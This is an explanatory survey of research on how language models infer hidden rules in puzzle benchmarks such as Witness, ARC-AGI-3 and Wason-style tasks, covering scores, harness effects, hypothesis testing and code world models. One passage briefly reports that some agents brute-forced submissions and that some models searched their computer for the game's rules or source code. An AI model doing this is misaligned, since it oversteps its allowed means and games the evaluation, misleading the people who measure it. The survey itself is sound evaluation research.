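Its puzzles follow the 2016 video game *The Witness*. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. In the original game, for example, a path may have to separate black squares from white ones. If a path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the cells at fault, so each failed attempt can provide evidence about the rules. The model receives the board as text, with a key to the symbols. It is told which actions submit the path and reset the level, but has to find out which action moves in which direction.

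The benchmark has 17 private games of 20 levels each. The first five levels introduce the rules on small grids. The rest use larger grids that require more planning. A run ends when the model fails to solve a level within 300 actions. People who had not seen the rules solved every level.

The researchers tested 18 models, with five runs per game. Fable 5 did best, solving 414 of 1,700 levels (24%), and Opus 5 solved 405. The models never reached many of the levels they failed to solve, since even Fable 5 averaged fewer than five solved levels per run. GPT-6 Astra solved slightly fewer levels than Fable 5 but completed 10 of its 85 runs, while Fable 5 completed two.

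The researchers used eight public games for the rule-card test to avoid leaking the private games' rules. The models played the first five levels of each game five times, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model played with no extra text, with a rule card, and with a control text of the same length. Both texts described what each action does. The control text also gave general advice about observing carefully, testing ideas and not wasting actions, but contained none of the game's hidden rules. The scores are RHAE, which compares the model's number of actions with a human's.

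| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rule card | Runs completed, control text | Runs completed, rule card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Without the control text, all of Opus 5's 38-point gain would seem to come from knowing the rules. About four of those points also appeared with the control text, so they may be due to knowing the game's controls or to the general advice. The control text matters even more for Qwen3.8-27B, whose score rose by 2.1 points with the card and by about half that with the control text. The remaining point is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

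*Witness* concludes that acquiring the rules is a major difficulty for Opus 5, while Qwen struggles even when it has them. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because Opus 5 completed all five levels in 34 of 40 runs even with the control text. Each run is worth at most 100 points, so the six incomplete runs can have lowered the average by at most 15 points (6/40 of 100). The card raised the average by 34 points, so at least 19 of them must have come from using fewer actions on levels that Opus 5 could solve anyway. In most runs with the control text, it found the rules, or enough of them to win, but used up actions doing so.

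The simple formula is unreliable for Qwen, which completed six runs with the card and six with the control text. The formula gives f = 6/6, which would mean that Qwen always finds the rules, but more plausibly a few games were easy both to work out and to solve. In the others, Qwen couldn't use the rules it was given, so the experiment can't show whether it would have found them.

The test also covers only the five introductory levels, so it doesn't show how well Opus 5 would do with a card on the larger grids, where planning is harder.

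### Practice on games with hidden rules

A weak result with the card doesn't have to be permanent. The researchers also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 other games, none of which shared its rules with the private ones. In each of 30 rounds, the model played every game eight times. A run earned a reward of

R = levels solved + 0.5 if it solved all of them − 0.005 × number of calls to the model

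For example, a run that solved four levels in 60 calls received a reward of 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. As in DeepSeek's method, the training favoured runs that did better than others on the same game. The reward did not depend on whether the rules the model wrote down were correct. In a variant, the researchers gave extra credit to calls in which the model first proposed a rule that it kept until the end of the game. This did not improve results further, perhaps because the model can also keep a false rule until the end.

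With extended reasoning switched off, training raised the model's score on the private games from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels it solved from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. This is a real but small improvement on unfamiliar rules. The untrained model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels with extended reasoning switched on, so the trained model without extended reasoning only roughly matched the untrained model with it.

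The trained model did much better with the rule card. On the eight public games, an early version from this training scored 15.9 with no extra text, 20.2 with the control text and 47.7 with the card. It completed 31 of 40 runs with the card, compared with six for the untrained model. Practice on hidden rules therefore improved the model's use of stated rules more than its ability to find rules. In 57% of its turns with the card, the trained model produced no plan, often after running out of tokens while thinking about the rules, and the harness made a random move instead. The gain might have been larger without these failures. However, the researchers used these same eight games to choose between versions of the trained model, which may have inflated its scores slightly.

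Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. Across four outside benchmarks, the trained model gained 4.1 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 6.2. The clearest gains were in deciphering invented codes, from 73.8% to 78.6%, and in choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses, from 86.3% to 88.6%. The evidence of improvement was weaker for discovering physical laws and for looking for counterexamples to a favoured hypothesis. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve with the same training.

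### Changing what the model sees and what it can run

A rule card can't show whether a model misreads the screen, so the researchers also varied how they presented the screen while keeping the rules hidden. Their standard harness gives the model the board as labelled text, its recent attempts, and a list of rules it has written down. One variation gave it the raw grid of 64 × 64 cells instead of the labelled text. A minimal harness, similar to ARC-AGI-3's standard one, also removed the rule list and other support. Prime Agent gave the model the raw images and let it write and run programs. The table gives RHAE scores on the private games.

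| Set-up | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, labelled text | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Same harness, raw grid | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal harness | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prime Agent, with code | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| Prime Agent, counting only moves typed without code | 4.4 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Opus 5 scored almost as well when it had to read the raw grid, so misreading the board did not limit its score. Kimi K3 lost about two thirds of its score and went from slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 to behind it. Testing only on the raw grid would have made Kimi K3 look much worse at finding rules than it is. The minimal harness lowered every score further, but it removed several kinds of support at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

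Code more than doubled the score of Opus 5, and the researchers checked how the programs had solved the levels. Some had simply submitted one path after another until the game accepted one. Others had played on through several levels without the model seeing them. When the researchers excluded such cases, Opus 5 still scored 55.3 and Kimi K3 scored 42.2, so blind trial and error explains only a small part of the gain. (Some models also searched their computer for the game's rules or source code, without success.)

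Under the stricter test in the bottom row of the table, a level counts only if the model typed the winning moves itself rather than copying them from a program's output. The first level that fails this test and every later level in the run score zero. Scores collapse under this test because programs chose nearly all of the winning moves. The models may still have inferred the rules, since a model that worked out a rule correctly and then wrote a program to find a path obeying it would get no credit. These scores also don't measure what the models could do without code, since Opus 5 scored 30.6 in the standard harness, where it had none.

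Prime Agent helped a great deal here but not in DiG-bench, even with the same model, probably because the games differ. A program can list the possible paths through a small grid and check each one against a proposed rule, but it helps less when the player hasn't thought of the necessary action, such as standing on the ~ while building a bridge.

### Strong models that know the rules and still lose

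Whether strong models can use the rules they know depends on how much planning the game requires, so the results for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may not hold for every game. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 114 levels across six puzzle games played with a mouse. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules and asked it to state the rules at intervals during play. Its answers make it possible to check whether it knows a rule instead of guessing from its score.

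The card raised the share of rules that the model stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions, the model could state every rule by the end, but in seven of those it still left levels unsolved.

In the game Bolt Unscrew, the player removes boards by moving the screws that hold them, and each screw needs an empty hole to go into. A move that frees no board uses up a hole, and once all the holes are full the level is lost, though the game doesn't announce this. With one hole left, three quarters of the models' moves filled it and lost the level. In 28 of 55 such moves, the model's stated reason was that the move would release a board. The models knew what a single move does but mispredicted its consequences, the same weakness that made Sokoban hard for them when the rules were written in PDDL.

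In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in Haunted Inn, a game whose rules the agent had learned by playing. The agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but it then filled the rooms without thinking ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest.

A model can also fail at carrying out its plan. In a test with simulated robots (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ICLWorld*), GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. Many of the tasks required precise movements or two arms, so a robot could fail even with the right rule and a sound plan.

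### Known rules and a hidden state

In another kind of test, the player knows the rules from the start but not the state. For example, a version of the five-cell game could come with a complete rule card but start with the controls either normal or swapped. The player would know T and G(s) but not c, and could find c by pressing L once.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built 474 games of this general type for *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the simplest game, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. The first two questions are enough to identify the number, because each halves the possibilities. In other games, the hidden item is a sequence, a tree or a network.

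Success rates for the seven models ranged from 43.7% for Qwen3-max to 74.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had won almost every DiG-bench game once it knew the rules, but it failed in about a quarter of these games despite knowing the rules. Many of these failures had little to do with reasoning. A game ended as soon as the model wrote a question or an answer in the wrong format, and Gemini did this 316 times. If that count covers all 2,370 plays (474 games at five levels of difficulty), it accounts for about half of Gemini's failures. An ordinary success rate also doesn't separate these formatting errors from failures of reasoning.

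The researchers also gave four of the models the answers to every permitted question about the state at once, so they no longer had to choose what to ask. GPT-5.4's score rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, and Qwen3-max improved slightly. Gemini fell from 74.2% to 70.8%, and DeepSeek-3.2 also did a little worse. Choosing good questions was evidently not the main difficulty, at least for these models. They often failed to combine the answers correctly even when they had all of them.

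Success rates fell further, to 57.6% for Gemini and 36.7% for GPT-5.4, when the program gave a wrong answer to the second question and corrected it on the next turn.

Hidden states and hidden rules are less distinct than they appear in the design. Fan and colleagues classify 210 of the games as inductive, meaning that the hidden item is itself a rule or pattern that the model must infer from examples. Gemini solved 62% to 70% of these, depending on the type of structure, and 72% to 87% of the deductive games, where the answer follows from the stated rules and the information given.

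### What else a rule card gives away

A rule card supplies missing rules and also saves the model the actions it would use to find them, as the action counts for Opus 5 show. The effect is largest in a benchmark like Witness, which compares the model with people who had to use actions to find the rules. DiG-bench avoids much of this problem by counting only wins, but its levels still have step limits, so a player who would have found the rule after another 20 steps counts as not having found it.

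A card also tells the player which possibilities to consider. Someone who learns that the ~ swaps the controls also learns that the controls can change, that the ~ is not decoration and that carrying the key may matter. Without the card, a player has to think of these possibilities before testing them. Some models might be able to work out the rest from a much vaguer hint, such as "the controls may change during the game". Those models would be good at testing ideas but poor at coming up with them, and we could not learn this by giving them the full rule card.

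A card can help the model read the screen, because a sentence about black and white squares tells it which symbols to look for. Some of the gain from the card may therefore come from better observation, even though the card is meant to isolate rule inference.

In some games, knowing the rules also gives a player most of the plan. Battleday and colleagues left strategy out of their descriptions, but a player who faces a triple barrier and knows that standing on the ~ triples the length of a bridge has little left to plan. Winning 69 games when given the rules therefore doesn't show that Gemini could handle a game such as Bolt Unscrew, where the rules are simple but the consequences of a move are hard to foresee.

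Finally, a card can't show why a model failed to find a rule. The model may never have tried the decisive experiment, or it may have tried it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Researchers could tell these apart by giving the model a record of a successful player's experiments, without the rules. If the model could then state the rules, its problem was choosing experiments. Fan and colleagues did something close to this for hidden states when they supplied every answer at once, but neither DiG-bench nor Witness reports such a test for hidden rules.

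## How models form and keep wrong hypotheses

A model that fails to find a game's rules may have no theory, or it may be following a wrong theory that fits everything it has seen so far. To discover the mistake, it needs an experiment that would turn out differently if the theory were false.

### Choosing a test that separates the rules

Suppose a player of the five-cell game presses L G R R R, expects to reach cell 4 and lands in cell 2. At least three rules explain this:

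- H1: entering the ~ with the key swaps the controls. (This is the true rule.)
- H2: entering the ~ always swaps the controls, with or without the key.
- H3: the controls swap once, after the fourth action, wherever the player is.

The table gives the cell where the player should end up under each rule, starting a new game each time.

| Presses | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L G R R R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
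| L G R R L L | 5 (wins) | 5 (wins) | 5 (wins) |
| R R | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| R L R L R | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Pressing R R would distinguish between the rules because it takes the player over the ~ without the key, which swaps the controls only under H2. Repeating the first sequence or winning the game would not distinguish between them.

Say the player starts by giving H2 a probability of 0.7, because it is the simplest, H1 a probability of 0.2 and H3 a probability of 0.1. In the real game, R R ends in cell 4. This is impossible under H2 and certain under the other two, so Bayes' rule gives

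p(H1 | cell 4) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3

p(H3 | cell 4) = 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 1/3

After two presses rule out the player's favourite rule, the player starts again and presses R L R L R. Under H3, the controls swap after the fourth press, so the fifth moves the player left into cell 1. Under H1, the controls never swap because the player has no key, so the fifth press moves the player into cell 3. In the real game, the player ends up in cell 3, which leaves only H1.

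A player who watches every press could skip the first test, because the second press of R L R L R moves the player right into cell 4 under H2 but left into cell 2 under the other two rules. But neither test protects against rules the player hasn't thought of, such as a ~ that swaps the controls only on the first visit with the key.

### False theories in 160 replays

The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines how models go wrong in ARC-AGI-3. It covers 160 replays with reasoning traces, the text in which a model explains what it is doing. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the traces with it, and had a person check the findings. The study describes three kinds of failure and identifies the first as the most common, but gives no counts.

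In that kind of failure, a model correctly notices what an action does but never turns this into a general rule. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew which action rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another action apply paint. It never combined the two, and it scored 0%. In the notation of the five-cell game, it had learned parts of T but apparently not G(s), which would have given it a reason to rotate the container before dipping it.

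In other replays, the model mistook a new game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a falling-sand simulation and as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle. Models also mistook various games for Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash, and used actions to test moves that make sense only in those four games.

Models also won levels while holding a false theory. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. Level 2 requires the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept its theory about clicking, extended it to "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. The same could happen to a player who believes H2 in the five-cell game, if they won with L G R R L L and then reached a level where the ~ lies between the start and the key.

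ARC Prize gives ar25 as another example, though the error there was different. Opus 4.7 correctly saw by step 4 that objects move as mirror images, and it cleared level 1. In level 2 the player can also move the mirror line, so the theory from level 1 was incomplete but not false. Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that the line could move, but it then abandoned this discovery for theories about punching holes and needing a flip.

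### Committing too early or not at all

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, whether or not it was right. In the game cn04, it had found by step 23 that rotating a shape and then placing it worked, but by step 60 it was pursuing an imaginary measure of progress along the top row. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't turn them into a plan. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never acted consistently on this.

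In the five-cell game, Opus 4.7 would be the player who settles on H2 after L G R R R, and GPT-5.5 would be the player who keeps adding to the list of possible rules. Pressing R R would help both players by refuting H2 and shortening the list.

Some of this contrast may come from the harness, which showed a model its earlier visible replies but not its private reasoning. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, tended to reply with only an action. So Opus 4.7 could reread its old theories on every turn, while a GPT model had to interpret the game afresh. That alone could make one model look stubborn and the other indecisive. It is unclear how far this applies to the GPT-5.5 replays, because the model returned no reasoning in its official run. ARC Prize based its interpretation on a separate run designed to draw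 out fuller explanations, and that design may also have changed how the model played.

### Mistakes in later replays

Both models scored below 0.5%, so their mistakes may not be typical of later models. Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% in June, worked out the mirror rule in ar25 by the fifth frame, noting that a blue shape had moved three cells left while an orange one moved three cells right. It cleared the level in 24 actions. In dc22 it discovered that switches connect parts of a maze and cleared three levels. On level 4 it then spent about 490 actions on five contradictory theories, often repeating the same click. It got further than Opus 4.7 but still had trouble revising what it had learned when a new level required a different approach.

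By July, at least one model's main difficulty had moved from finding the rules to using them. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always identified the core mechanics and lost later, in planning or execution. The standard harness's memory limits probably caused some of those planning failures.

Stronger models write their theories more precisely. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's notes record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact shorthand. An equation predicts an exact position, so one observation that doesn't match refutes it, while a vague comparison with Tetris can fit almost any observation. But both accounts describe successful runs, so they don't show that the notation caused the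 success.

The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems could solve. It found instead that once a frontier model has inferred the mechanics, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. The best models now score close to 100%, so the failures in the 160 replays are no longer typical of them on these games. Weaker models still make similar mistakes.

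### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Replays can't easily show whether a model favours its current theory, because an action may be a test, a step towards the goal or both. A simpler task from psychology separates testing from pursuing a goal. In 1960 Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them the numbers fit a hidden rule. Participants proposed other triples, learned whether each one fit, and announced the rule when they were ready. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers increasing by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but can't tell from it which rule is right because the triple fits both.

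*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Only six people were right at their first announcement, although 21 eventually found the rule. The ratio of tests that contradicted a person's current theory to tests that fit it averaged 1.79 for the six who were right the first time and 0.24 for the others. The preference for tests that fit one's theory became known as confirmation bias.

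Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that such tests can be useful, depending on how the theory relates to the truth. *FALSIFYBENCH* explains that if the theory is too narrow, as in Wason's task, everything that fits it also fits the true rule, so only an example outside the theory can expose the error. If the theory is too broad, an example inside it can expose the error. H2 is too broad because it predicts a swap without the key. For a player who believes H2, pressing R R is a confirming test in Wason's sense, but it refutes H2.

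### Models as testers of their own theories

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted the task for language models, using 50 hidden rules about three numbers, such as x < y < z. A model could try up to 30 triples and then had one chance to state the rule as a Python function. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 14 of the 50 rules right. In ten more games it found the main idea but missed a detail, such as whether two of the numbers could be equal.

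Models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V2.5 tried about 27 triples per game, but nearly ten were repeats, which gave no new information because the rules involve no chance. OpenAI's o1-preview almost never repeated a test, but it stopped after about eight and got 12 rules right. Banatt and colleagues also describe models that kept testing equal numbers after finding that three equal numbers fit the rule. They didn't measure how common this was, so *WILT* shows that models of 2024 tested theories badly, but not how much of this was confirmation bias.

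Jhaveri and colleagues measured how often models test triples that fit their current guess about a hidden rule. They chose starting triples that fit four different rules and made each rule the hidden one in turn, for a total of 80 games. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fit the hidden rule. A program checked whether the triple also fit the guess. They tested eleven set-ups, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. With a plain prompt, every set-up proposed more triples that fit its guess than triples that contradicted it.

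They also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. After 2, 4, 6, for example, it might try decreasing numbers. In Dual-Goal, the model looks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other triples, called MED. A "no" then counts as an example of MED instead of a failure. The table shows the share of games in which some models found the rule, with Wason's ratio in brackets.

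| Model | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the six set-ups with extended reasoning. The five without it rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell from 19% to 13% with Dual-Goal, perhaps because tracking two rules was too difficult for them.

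Models that ran more contradicting tests generally found the rule more often, but the table suggests this is only part of the explanation. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Think-in-Opposites helped QwQ-32B without noticeably changing its ratio. The remedies may also work by making the model try more varied triples or reason more. The study can't rule this out because none of the three prompts offers neutral advice of the same length.

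*FALSIFYBENCH* found a similar pattern in word games where the player has 20 turns to find a hidden semantic category. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests fit its current theory. For models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests did, and the best of these models solved 41 games. Across all the models, those that ran more confirming tests won fewer games (correlation −0.78). This doesn't mean that contradicting tests are always better, because these games mostly lead players to a theory that is too narrow.

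In games they lost, models also proposed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of its lost games. These proposals may be a result of losing rather than its cause, because lost games run to the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for strange ideas, and a model may turn to spelling only after its better theories have failed.

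### Comparing models with people

Wason discovered the bias in people, but comparing his results with the models' doesn't show whether people or models are more prone to it, because the experiments were too different. Wason's volunteers faced a single rule and could stop whenever they liked, while the models faced 16 rules and played a fixed number of rounds.

People and a model both played ls20, so recordings of the game allow a closer comparison. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is not a frontier model. After making the key match the goal, one person paused for 3.6 seconds and stepped again on the tile that turns the key. This undid the match but showed again what the tile did. In a comparable position, the model wrongly inferred that it had collected the tile, and it walked to the goal. The goal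 would open under both this theory and the correct one, so reaching it couldn't reveal the mistake. The model corrected itself nine calls after first misreading the tile.

Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand keeps people investigating a puzzle even when they can already reach the goal, but the evidence is thin. Nine of 18 human players turned the key again before entering the goal, while the model did so in one of its four plays in the same set. In a different set of recordings, five of six people stepped on the turning tile only once in level 1, while the model stepped on it at least five times in three of four plays. In two of those plays, the model had mistaken a matching key for the end of the level, so extra steps on a tile don't necessarily show curiosity.

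The model also sometimes kept its plan when something unexpected happened. In each of four plays of level 3, the player ran into a strip that throws it to the next wall. The model attributed this to a faulty position function, a teleport or moving walls, and spent five to nine replies on the problem without changing its plan. Some of its other theories conflicted with measurements it had already made, much as some chess answers contradicted the moves they had recorded.

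### Remedies beyond the number game

Training can help models keep testing their hypotheses better without a special prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests written under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. A small model that learned from a larger one almost tripled its success rate in the number game. Models trained on their own tests also improved at the Blicket test, in which a player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. They also got better at correcting their mathematics. With up to five retries, the small model solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% before training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance.

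Similar remedies have helped less on ARC-AGI-3. Aioanei and colleagues went back to points where their model had made a serious error and sampled new replies. At one point in the game ft09, the model had miscopied a single cell. It got the next step right in about one of 16 replies with no help, in none with general advice to check its work, and in eight when a note stated the fact it had missed. Over whole games, such notes and other aids barely changed the average score, which was 19.19 with them and 18.84 without. Fine-tuning made the model check its rules far more often, but the fine-tuned model completed fewer new levels within the time limit.

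The difference probably lies in the advice given and the resources a test uses. "Propose a triple with the opposite property" describes how to construct a test, while a model told to "check your work" has to find the error unaided. Testing uses up nothing in the number game, but in ARC-AGI-3 it uses up actions, and long reasoning takes time and memory, so a model also has to judge which doubts are worth resolving. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* cites the 160 replays as a reason to write the theory as a program and run it against the game's history, so that software does some of the checking.

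### How far to trust a written trace

Most of this evidence relies on what models write about their own theories, which may not be the theories that determine their next actions. In all four model plays that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the model named the new colour tile at the start of level 3 in ls20, once calling it a "color wheel". In three of those plays, it then walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life, although someone reading only its text might have concluded that it understood the rule. All seven people in the recordings stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile.

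What a model mentions can also change without affecting how it plays. In another experiment, the researchers restored a game and the model's conversation to a chosen point, then let the model continue with or without a note about a colour that had appeared briefly between two screens. Across three points in different games, the model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations with the note and 9 of 30 without it, but completed the level in 14 of 30 either way. However, in VC33, the game that had given the researchers the idea, the note raised completions from 9 to 17 out of 20 from one restored point.

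The same method shows that explaining a single failed replay is risky. From four points in lost levels, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 continuations without any help. A reader of the original trace would probably have found a convincing reason for the failure, but the model often succeeded from the same position with the same history.

Readers of traces can also disagree. In May, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 read the mirror rule in ar25 correctly at step 4. In June, it wrote that the model brute-forced the same level in 136 actions and "never verbalized the rule". The two accounts may describe different runs, but if they describe the same one, ARC Prize drew opposite conclusions from a single trace. The analysts also knew the correct strategy, so they could easily read a half-formed version of it into an ambiguous sentence.

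The coding instructions in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) let an annotator record a commitment that an agent never wrote down, if its actions imply that it has settled on an answer and will not revise it. This rule covers cases like the walk to the wrong-coloured goal, but it depends on the annotator's judgement.

Another approach is to make the agent keep better records. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and cites a piece of evidence for every change. This log is easier to audit than free text, although the model still writes it. In the paper's three tasks, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. The agent's first guesses may have been good, or it may have interpreted the evidence to suit them, and the log alone doesn't show which.

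A model's actions tell researchers more about which rule it is using when the two rules call for different actions. Suppose a model states H1, is standing on the ~ without the key, and needs to go right. It will press R if it is acting on H1 and L if it is actually acting on H2. Researchers can set up such positions by restoring a game, and can have the model predict the result of a press before making it. These checks also work without a reasoning trace, which matters for the strongest systems. For example, ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the provider adapter preserves for GPT-6 Astra.

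## Writing the inferred rules as a program

A model that describes a game's rules in prose can be vague, and may contradict its description a few moves later. If it writes the rules as a program that predicts the next screen, software can run the program on every press so far and list the wrong predictions. A search algorithm can also use the program as a copy of the game, trying thousands of presses without using up any real ones. The model learns by editing the program, while its weights stay the same.

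### Code world models before Schema

The idea is older than today's agents. Zeng and colleagues mention a 2021 system by Pedro Tsividis and others that learned explicit theories of a game's objects, how they interact and how the game can end. Language models later made it possible to write such theories in a general-purpose language like Python.

In WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024), a language model writes one function that predicts the effects of actions and another that predicts the reward. If the functions don't match the agent's experience, the model revises them. A search procedure chooses which version to revise, favouring versions that fit the experience and under which the agent could still earn a reward. In the same year, Nicola Dainese and others had a language model write simulators from recordings of earlier play. In 2025, TheoryCoder combined a program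 of this kind with high-level symbolic planning, and PoE-World combined many small programs into a probabilistic model.

In these systems, a fixed procedure decided when the language model wrote or repaired code, and researchers usually supplied the objects and properties in the state. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets only a grid of colours, so the model also has to work out what the objects are. Rodionov (2026) tried the approach on these games in May, in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. Several similar systems appeared over the summer.

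### The five-cell game as code

A model that knows everything about the five-cell game except the swap could write the function below. The input `seen` holds what the screen shows, which is the player's cell and whether the player has the key. The input `memory` is for anything the screen doesn't show and starts as `False`.

```python
def predict(memory, seen, press):
    cell, key = seen
    if press == "G":
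        return (cell, key or cell == 1), memory
    step = 1 if press == "R" else -1
    new = cell + step
    if new < 1 or new > 5 or (new == 5 and not key):
        new = cell
    return (new, key), memory
```

A search inside this program finds the plan L G R R R R. In the real game, the first four presses go as predicted. The fifth should take the player to cell 4, but the player lands in cell 2. That observation refutes the program, and the model adds four lines:

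```python
def predict(memory, seen, press):
    cell, key = seen
    if press == "G":
        return (cell, key or cell == 1), memory
    step = 1 if press == "R" else -1
    if memory:               # new: the controls are swapped
        step = -step         # new
    new = cell + step
    if new < 1 or new > 5 or (new == 5 and not key):
        new = cell
    if new == 3:             # new: the player enters the ~
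        memory = not memory  # new
    return (new, key), memory
```

The revised program reproduces all five presses. A search from the player's current position finds L R R, which wins.

The program is still wrong because it swaps the controls whenever the player enters cell 3, even without the key. The player has only entered that cell with the key, so the record doesn't contradict the program. As before, restarting and pressing R R would expose the error. Changing `if new == 3` to `if new == 3 and key` fixes it.

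### How Schema works

Schema, which Zeng and colleagues presented in September 2026, gives a language model a permanent folder for its files, along with tools for four operations. The model decides when to use each tool.

**Hypothesise.** The model writes a program P that takes its own memory z, the current observation o and an action a, and predicts the next observation ô:

(ô(t+1), z(t+1)) = P(z(t), o(t), a(t))

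P is the model's attempt at the transition function T, plus a way to turn the screen into objects. P also predicts whether the action wins or loses the level.

**Certify.** The harness replays the history H(t), which contains every action so far and its result, and collects the wrong predictions:

M(P, H(t)) = { i < t : ô(i+1) ≠ o(i+1) }

The program passes if this set is empty, that is, if M(P, H(t)) = ∅. With the five presses above numbered from 0, the first version of the five-cell program has M = {4} and the revised version has M = ∅. The harness reports each mismatch with the predicted and actual results. Replaying the whole history also shows whether a repair has broken a rule that used to work.

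To plan, the model names a target and a search method, such as breadth-first search, and the harness searches inside P. The target can be a win or a position in which the model could test an uncertain rule. The model may also write out a series of actions without searching.

**Act.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. As long as the two match, it continues without calling the language model. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and sends the unexpected result to the model.

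On level 3 of ls20, the program had no rule for the tile that changes the key's colour, so it predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. In the replay, the program predicted 138 of 139 results correctly, and after a revision it predicted all 139. A breadth-first search through 795 distinct states found a route to the goal.

### Results on public games

Zeng and colleagues used RHAE scores to compare Schema with each developer's own coding software, Claude Code or Codex, on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Code and Codex already let a model keep notes and run code.

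| Model | Coding software | Schema | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |

Fable 5 had scored only about 20% on these games in the standard harness. With Schema, it completed all 183 levels in 57% of the actions in the human baseline. Each score in the September table comes from a single model, which makes these figures easier to interpret than the score of about 99% that Zeng and colleagues had announced in July. That earlier score came from running Opus 4.8 first, rerunning its weak games with Fable 5 and keeping the better result for each game.

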